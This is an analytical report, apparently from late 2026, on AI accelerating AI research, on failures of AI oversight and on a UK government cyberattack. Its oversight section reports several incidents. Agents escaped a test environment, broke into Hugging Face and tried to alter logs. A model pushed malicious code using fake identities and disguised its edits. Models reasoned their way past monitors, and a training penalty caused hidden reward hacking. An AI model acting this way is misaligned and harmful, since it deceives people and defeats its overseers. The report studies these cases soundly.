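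*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much this omission can matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

Capability indexes show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December, METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in the underlying model.

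The loss record's main weakness as evidence for the directors' claim is that it doesn't show causes. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong thread, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in March it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company then fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it had already built up, loss would have dropped steeply with little help from AI. Without claiming that this was definitely true, gw argued that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

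AI may well have helped OpenAI as it seems to have helped Anthropic, but no outsider has examined OpenAI's staffing, experiments and computing power the way METR examined Anthropic's. The loss record is therefore good evidence that pretraining got faster at one company, but only weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

It is somewhat better evidence for what the directors wrote about timing. The break came in February, and the public learned of it in November. Even then, OpenAI did not have to publish. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of the company. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

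### From faster researchers to a closed loop

All of this evidence concerns companies where people still direct the research. Anthropic staff told METR about early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of training, but most of what they described was AI helping human researchers. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it was not inevitable.

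While people remain in the process, they limit how fast it can go. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the last tenth at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth as long as before, and no improvement in the AI could shorten it further. An AI system that also did the last tenth would remove that limit, but it would also remove the point at which someone could notice a mistake, which is why the directors and Burnham cared about people leaving the process.

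In a closed loop, where AI does all the work of developing AI, progress could speed up or slow down. Suppose AI's ability first doubles in twelve months. If each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, all the later doublings together would, on paper, fit into another three years. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, progress slows down. The outcome depends on whether better AI finds new ideas faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find. METR's *Notes* describe work by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on this question, but no one can yet measure the answer directly.

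Computing power is the most obvious limit on how much AI can speed up AI development. In Cotra's simple model, a hundred times as much research labour with the same computers gives only ten times the output. Experiments also take time. An AI agent may set one up in an afternoon, but it still has to wait for the training run, which can take months if the run is large. A company could reduce both problems by choosing its experiments better, so research judgement becomes more valuable as other research tasks get easier.

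Some evidence about AI's judgement also supports the sceptics. In March METR reported that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automated test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures of progress. On that measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and could not use outside tools, so they could not make up for a poor choice by trying many times. AI may be much worse at deciding which questions to ask than at tasks where a computer can check its answers.

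The gap may not last. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a test of making training code run faster, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to about 52 times in roughly a year. These are still engineering tasks with a result to aim at, though the less clearly specified ones require some judgement.

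Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This finding is important if correct, but according to Mowshowitz, the bottleneck analysis is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

Forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation, with the speed-up compounding, would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal trends and got nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. In February, before most of this evidence existed, Kwa used a simple model to estimate that 99% automation would arrive in about 2032. The earlier dates assume that nothing causes a delay. In a process with this many parts, something probably will, though the delay might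 last only months.

The evidence from Anthropic reasonably supports Burnham's remark that recursive self-improvement had come closer, in the sense that AI now does more of the work of developing AI and does it faster. It does not establish how far there is left to go. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

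## Evidence on whether people can oversee current AI systems

De Zoete and Burnikell's other main claim was that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no one has reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The first part is fairly easy to check because three organisations published detailed accounts of their own failures between August and October 2026. OpenAI and AISI each described tests in which AI agents acted against real companies or people. Google described a training run in which a model wrote less about its shortcuts while apparently taking more of them.

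### How people oversee an AI system

Developers begin with alignment training. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) counts keeping within the limits developers set as part of alignment. The training does not always work, so people also need to oversee the model. They test it before release, watch what it does, read its written reasoning and keep a way to stop it.

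Testers give a model tasks, some of which tempt it to misbehave, and look at what it does. They can cover only the situations they think of and have time to test. Anthropic reviewed its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before letting its own staff use it widely as an agent. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company.

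While an agent works, people can check the commands it runs and the data it sends. Agents produce far too much of this for anyone to read, so developers use other AI models to review it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, mostly by looking for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute per record, that review would have taken one person about 85 years of full-time work. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained access to real companies' systems during tests, and nothing else as serious, which suggests such cases are rare. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August.

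A model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", can show what it is about to do. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning was much better at catching cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. They added that nobody knew how completely the written reasoning reflected the process that produced the answer.

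Before people can stop an AI system, they have to know that there is something to stop and think it serious enough to act on. They can then end the run, disconnect the machine or cancel a password.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. In July OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment it intended to isolate from the public internet. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tests they were taking.

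The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that some of the models tried to delete or alter records of their actions. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). The company said that such agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

OpenAI said the attack was a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that it never meant to release. It also argued that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently examined the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack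 on Hugging Face* that their findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's chronology is more worrying than its explanation. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took an affected system offline and tightened its controls. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

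The monitoring therefore worked at least twice before the break-in, but the people who saw the alarms and found their source underestimated it. The argument about product guardrails does not really address this, because OpenAI already had enough information to act on. The delay may also have made the problem worse, because the prototype's agents were trained while agents were exchanging messages in this way and may have learned to do it.

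The incident does not show that a model on sale to the public would behave this way with its safeguards on, and one incident cannot show how often such things happen. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the company could still have stopped its agents, but for eleven days it did not know that it needed to. This was a failure of oversight, though better procedures could probably have prevented much of it.

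### AISI's test in July

Less than a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, AISI had a similar problem with one of its own tests. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

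Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It then created fake identities to press the maintainer, the person who looks after the project, to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

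AISI accepted part of the blame, writing that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. That error cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went outside the rules even when they had everything they needed. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It explained that such an instruction had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, so it was relying on that training to make the agents leave people alone, which it did not do.

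UK AISI responded much faster than OpenAI. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. In the meantime, a careful maintainer protected the project. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

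The nine runs out of 43, about a fifth, are not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 does such things, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs might have gone differently if the first had not happened.

### The October replay

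AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this and whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned the model to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, this time in a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs.

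The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack separately. After about four edits on average, most of its answers were that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in this comparison frequently went ahead even when their own answers were that a real person would be harmed. The gap between answers and actions was smaller for some models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, the results suggest that interviewing a model is not a reliable way to judge how it will act.

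The researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 then stopped in 22 of 25 runs, but three failures is a lot for a direct prohibition. The prohibition might work better in the developer's or user's own instructions, where such a limit would normally appear.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by writing that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported carrying on. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

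This weakens oversight that depends on reading a model's reasoning. A monitor that finds a calm explanation of why an action is harmless may let the action pass. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic had concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason. A monitor also can't rely on finding thoughts about harm, because only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

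In a second experiment, the researchers ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
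| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's results are the best evidence against the directors' pessimism. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Anthropic's later models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never attacked. If better training explains the difference, Anthropic largely fixed a serious fault within about four months, and safety methods can improve quickly once a developer knows what is wrong.

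The newer models may instead have recognised the test. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that holds back because it suspects it is being tested might not hold back otherwise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's researchers wrote that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

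Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it took the exercise for fiction, it may have attacked more readily than it would have with a real person, and its 32% could be too high. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs. Even at face value, no attacks in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a widely used agent could meet situations like these far more than 300 times.

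None of this behaviour looks like an AI pursuing its own aims against its developers. In both July incidents, the agents were trying to finish their task by means that nobody had approved. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for more hostile behaviour and found no confirmed case of any of them sabotaging safety research.

### Google's training penalty

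Models in training often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. A model's written reasoning often reveals reward hacking, so developers may be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the answers associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention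 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These last two figures are percentages of the shortcuts the model took, not of its tasks. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning 89 and not mentioning 11. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the total, it later took 126 over the same number of tasks, mentioning 80 and not mentioning 46. In this example the model was cheating more, and its unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, but someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have seen a small improvement, and someone who counted the telltale words would have seen a large one.

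In a comparable Google run, the process that scored the model no longer had access to its reasoning. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The evidence is limited because the run was small and wasn't used in any product, and Google had to infer the unmentioned shortcuts from the answers. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful. But a developer could unintentionally make the reasoning less informative while seeing figures that appeared to show progress. This risk is especially relevant to OpenAI, whose response to the Hugging Face incident includes more monitoring of written reasoning.

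### More capable systems

The cases give the directors good grounds to write that current techniques have significant limitations. It is harder to draw conclusions from them about much more capable systems, and there is a reasonable case for optimism. Many of the faults were ordinary. OpenAI discounted its alarms, and AISI left internet access on and did not monitor its test as it ran. AISI is now restricting internet access and introducing real-time monitoring, and OpenAI is isolating its tests more strictly. These measures should also help with a more capable model.

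They will help less outside tests. Companies want agents that can use the internet and work on real systems for hours without supervision, and a developer cannot seal off an agent whose job is to deal with the outside world. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work.

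The models also gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 and the other recent Anthropic models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, and a more capable model would meet fewer of those. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted attacks rose with capability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. That is only three models, and the last figure is doubtful, but one would expect this pattern if the less capable models had refrained partly because they were unable to attack.

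Testing may also become less informative. To show that its methods would still work on a much more capable model, a developer would need a realistic test that the model did not recognise as a test. AISI already finds this difficult. Its researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident because the model noticed the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

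## The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Four days before Burnham spoke to the MPs on 30 November, someone attacked the computer systems of the DWP, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The attack gave him a more immediate reason to talk about AI than anything the laboratories had found in their tests, and he told the MPs that the attacker had used AI. He may well be right, but the government had published almost none of its evidence. An attack of this kind is also a different danger from the one de Zoete and Burnikell described in their letter.

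### What happened at the DWP

The incident came to light on the night of Thursday 26 November, according to the Associated Press report *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Early the next morning, the department told claimants in a short notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), that it had taken some services offline as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to access its systems without authorisation. Because the DWP took the services offline itself, the length of the outage is a poor guide to how much damage the attacker did.

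The closure affected the online portals for the state pension, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), citing The Independent, reports that 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online journals. By Monday, the fourth day, nobody could make a new claim or update an existing one online, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026). Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026) reported on Tuesday that the services were still down and that the government had given no date for their return.

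The DWP said that regular payments, about 2.5 million a day, would continue as normal. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* reports that some claimants described missed or late payments and that 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines, but it is a brief secondary summary, so these claims need better support. The people most at risk were probably those with no regular payment to rely on, because they were new claimants or their circumstances had just changed. The charity Citizens Advice wrote guidance for them, *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, which covers missing payments, backdating a claim and avoiding sanctions (benefit cuts for missing a requirement).

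Burnham told the MPs there was no evidence "at this point" that the attacker had taken personal data, and the department said the same. Martin treats the question as open because some of the affected systems held personal data. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority, was investigating with the DWP and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The government had not named a suspect. Downing Street said on the Friday that it had no evidence of an attack on other departments.

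### How firmly the government blamed AI

On Saturday Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, would not discuss the cause. Two days later Burnham began an answer to the MPs by saying only that the "speed and nature" of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI, which was closer to his office's wording, but he went on to say that the government was "confirming" it. McFadden told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools.

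Press reports drew on both versions. Self wrote near the top of his article that Burnham had "confirmed" the use of AI, but further down he wrote that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack had "indicated" it. The Straits Times reported that there was "evidence" of AI assistance. Self's use of "confirmed" is defensible, since Burnham had used the word himself, but someone who read only the opening would have thought the investigations were over.

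The speed of an attack is reasonable evidence that AI was used. Two days before the DWP attack, the NCSC had described a wave of incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", which let AI agents carry out the steps of a cyberattack. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, developers originally made these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. They work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn from each failure. They are also noisy, and so easy to detect. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's account of attempts to find and exploit weaknesses across an organisation's internet-facing services "in quick succession". An investigator who saw that pattern at the DWP would have had good reason to suspect one of these frameworks.

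But ordinary scripts also run quickly and continuously, and attackers used them long before AI agents existed. The inference depends on whether investigators can tell a script from an agent, perhaps because an agent changes its approach after a failure in ways that a script would not. Burnham may have meant this by the "nature" of the attack, though he did not explain it. He was also describing what staff observed "when the attack became apparent", so whoever was responsible could have got in earlier by a slower method, such as a stolen password.

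"AI-enabled" is also a broad term. It could describe a criminal who asked a chatbot to repair a script, or an agent that planned and carried out the whole attack. Martin points out that Burnham did not say which he meant, and that the government had not disclosed which agency made the assessment. Investigators may have better evidence, and it would be sensible to keep it from the attacker. Based on public information, AI probably played some part in the attack, but it is impossible to say how large.

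### The November figure

Burnham also told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times wrote that there had been more such attacks, but the NCSC's count includes only those that someone notices, decides involved AI and reports.

November had more reports than May to October combined, so its count was more than six times the monthly average for that period. If there had been 60 reports over those six months, for example, the average would have been 10 a month and November would have had at least 61.

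The newspaper gave no underlying counts. If there had been only six reports in half a year, seven in November would have been enough. The average also doesn't show when the earlier reports arrived. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September, so September and October probably account for much of the earlier total. Suppose the six monthly counts were 2, 2, 2, 2, 20 and 32. They add up to 60 again, but a November count of 61 would be less than twice October's, which is still fast growth but not a sudden sixfold jump.

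The label is also a problem, because victims see connections, commands and altered files and usually have to guess what produced them. The noisy frameworks are the easiest to recognise, particularly because the NCSC has named several, including Artex, which it considered predominant. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a more convincing email leaves much less evidence. The count therefore probably misses many quieter uses of AI and includes some attacks by ordinary scripts.

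Organisations also had more reason to look for AI as the autumn went on. Artex was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI issued a warning about it. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency published its description of the frameworks. In the last week of November, an IT team might well have recorded "AI agent" for the same activity it would have recorded as "automated scanning" in June.

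Suppose that the true number of AI-assisted attacks was the same every month, and that victims recognised and reported a fixed share of them until November. Better recognition could then explain the whole figure only if that share was below one in six, because otherwise the previous six months' reports would at least equal the total number of attacks in November. If the share was higher, either attacks increased or victims began blaming AI for attacks that did not involve it. A share below one in six is quite plausible, so the figure alone does not show whether attacks increased.

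Other evidence does suggest a real increase. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, recorded more cyber incidents in October than in any other month of the past 18, and 52% more than in the previous peak, in May 2025 (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). This count does not depend on anyone recognising that AI was used. However, it covers a different month and only one sector, and October was only the second-highest month in five years. If attackers were switching from older tools to AI, total incidents could also rise by much less than AI-assisted ones.

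Martin said at the start of November that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses to match the surge in newly discovered ones. There could still have been a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, because the NCSC found that these attacks used familiar weaknesses. AI-assisted attacks probably did rise sharply in the autumn, but Burnham's figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

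### AISI's network test

The day after the hearing, AISI published a result that supports Burnham's concern better than his figure does. It had tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had ever made. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

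AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for the models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a weakness the builders had missed. The two newer models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
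| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete wrote on X that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so he probably knew the results when he signed the letter to Burnham on the 29th.

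The test conditions favoured the attacker. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI states that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how they would perform in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. These runs cannot show how often the models would have got in without the error, although it makes the test more realistic in one respect, since real networks contain mistakes too. The absence of defenders probably matters more, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, and somebody at the DWP did notice the attack.

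Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was already using in its tests in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the two later models never failed a completed run on the same network. The safeguards on public versions may stop most people from using this ability, but only if the developer keeps them in place and attackers don't get round them. Anyone can download an open model and run it without safeguards. If open models reach the same level, the lack of safeguards that makes the test look unrealistic will be normal for criminals.

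The NCSC responded to the result with Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A month earlier, in *Cyber chief*, the NCSC had forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. One of its technology chiefs, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

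None of this shows how the DWP attacker worked. AISI measured what a model could do in a laboratory, and investigators have to establish what happened at the DWP. In the incidents the NCSC described, attackers used "cheap, capable open models" or access bought from illegal resellers, along with common tools and old weaknesses. An attacker using those methods doesn't need a model that can defeat a hardened network. The test makes it more credible that AI could break into a government department, but a much weaker system might have been enough for the DWP attack.

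### Misuse and loss of control

On 30 November, Burnham spoke about two easily confused dangers: misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. From what the government has disclosed, the DWP attack was a case of misuse. If an AI system was involved, it presumably did what the attacker wanted.

The attack is therefore very weak evidence for de Zoete and Burnikell's conclusion, which was about loss of control. The Prime Minister's Office made this unclear in its release. After several paragraphs on self-improving AI, it discussed keeping people safe at home, "with the recent attack on DWP showing why this matters". That is a fair point about cyber defence, but a reader who had just read the warning about humans losing control could easily have mistaken the attack for an early example of it.

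Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. If developers solved the control problem completely, so that every model did exactly what its user asked, criminals would have a more reliable tool. Protecting against misuse requires developers to check who is using their models and to make the models refuse some requests. It also requires everyone else to strengthen their networks. Those measures would do little if a company could no longer correct its own system.

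The two dangers do overlap. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and the break-in looked much like a criminal attack to the company's security staff. Good network defences help against both dangers. A model that can get through a hardened corporate network might also get through the barriers its developer relies on to contain it. Zero Energy is therefore relevant to the directors' argument in a way that the DWP attack is not, although AISI had told the models to break in.

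The DWP attack is unlikely to have been another case of AI agents acting on their own, although events in July showed that this is possible. The DWP called the attack deliberate, McFadden called it malicious, and nothing public suggests that a test went wrong. The possibility can't be ruled out until investigators identify who was responsible.

### Investigations, money and a bill

The domestic measures Burnham announced mostly concerned ordinary cyber security. He ordered an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack, though Martin could not see how it would differ from the normal procedure after such an incident. Burnham also asked the DWP to arrange an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government, and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

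The reviewers will have earlier findings to work from. When the government launched its Government Cyber Action Plan in January, it admitted that its approach to its own security had failed over many years. It also dropped an earlier target of protecting all government organisations against known weaknesses by 2030, which it judged impossible to meet. This is worrying because the NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers use known weaknesses. The finding also means that the remedy is largely familiar. The NCSC wrote that organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following existing good practice.

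Burnham's main legal measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Those covered would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for breaking the rules. The reporting duty would also produce better figures than the ones Burnham had to rely on, although the number of reported attacks would probably jump when it took effect, even if actual attacks had not increased.

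The bill's new rules would not have covered the DWP. The government promised an amendment, but only one committing it to review whether the rules should apply to government services. One argument for caution is that fining a public department moves money from one part of the state to another. That objection does not apply to prompt reporting. If a department can tell the NCSC about an attack within a day, as the DWP seems to have done, it is hard to see why the law should not require it.

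The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office gave no breakdown of the £500 million. The split matters because testing models is mainly a way to learn about AI's dangers, while new defences for a council would help against any attacker. More detail may come in the National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December after repeated delays. The plan deals with criminals and hostile states that threaten the wider economy, and Burnham's office called it a "generational upgrade".

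The advice that reached most people came from Narayan, the AI minister, who suggested on BBC radio on 2 December that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", as Barker (2026) reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Narayan said he had two accounts himself and that British banks were among the best protected in the world, but that "each of us has to take a degree of responsibility". Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, had made a similar suggestion in The Times, according to Woollacott.

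The advice is cheap and sensible for someone whose bank has an outage, provided they keep some money in the other account. It would not have helped a Universal Credit claimant who could not reach their journal that week. Claer Barrett pointed out in The Straits Times' *Does the AI panic mean it's time to stash cash* (2026) that the advice also would not help if the whole banking system went down.

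## The AI Cabinet Committee

The government's response to the DWP attack involved a department, a cyber agency, the Cabinet Secretary and the AI minister. Responsibility for frontier AI was at least as divided, and on 30 November Burnham announced a new committee of ministers on AI. The Prime Minister's Office said only, in a single sentence, that Burnham would chair it and that its purpose was "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". That leaves unclear whether the committee will make decisions or mostly approve those already made by others, as some Cabinet committees do.

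### How Cabinet committees work

The Cabinet, made up of the most senior ministers, takes the government's biggest decisions, and smaller groups of ministers called Cabinet committees decide many other questions on its behalf. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* defines these committees by their power to take "collective decisions that are binding across government". The Prime Minister chooses the members and sets the terms of reference, a short statement of what the committee is for. He can also create or abolish a committee at will, according to *Cabinet committees*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a think tank. These committees are part of the government, unlike the parliamentary Liaison Committee.

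A Cabinet committee can make decisions that bind ministers, unlike an adviser or a taskforce. Suppose the Health Secretary wants hospitals to start using a new AI model at once, but the Home Secretary thinks criminals could misuse it too easily. An adviser could only recommend an answer, and a taskforce could only draw up a plan. A committee could settle the dispute, and the minister who lost the argument would then have to carry out the decision and defend it in public. Wikipedia's *Cabinet of the United Kingdom* notes that, under the Ministerial Code, the rulebook for ministers, unresolved arguments are among the main business of the Cabinet and its committees.

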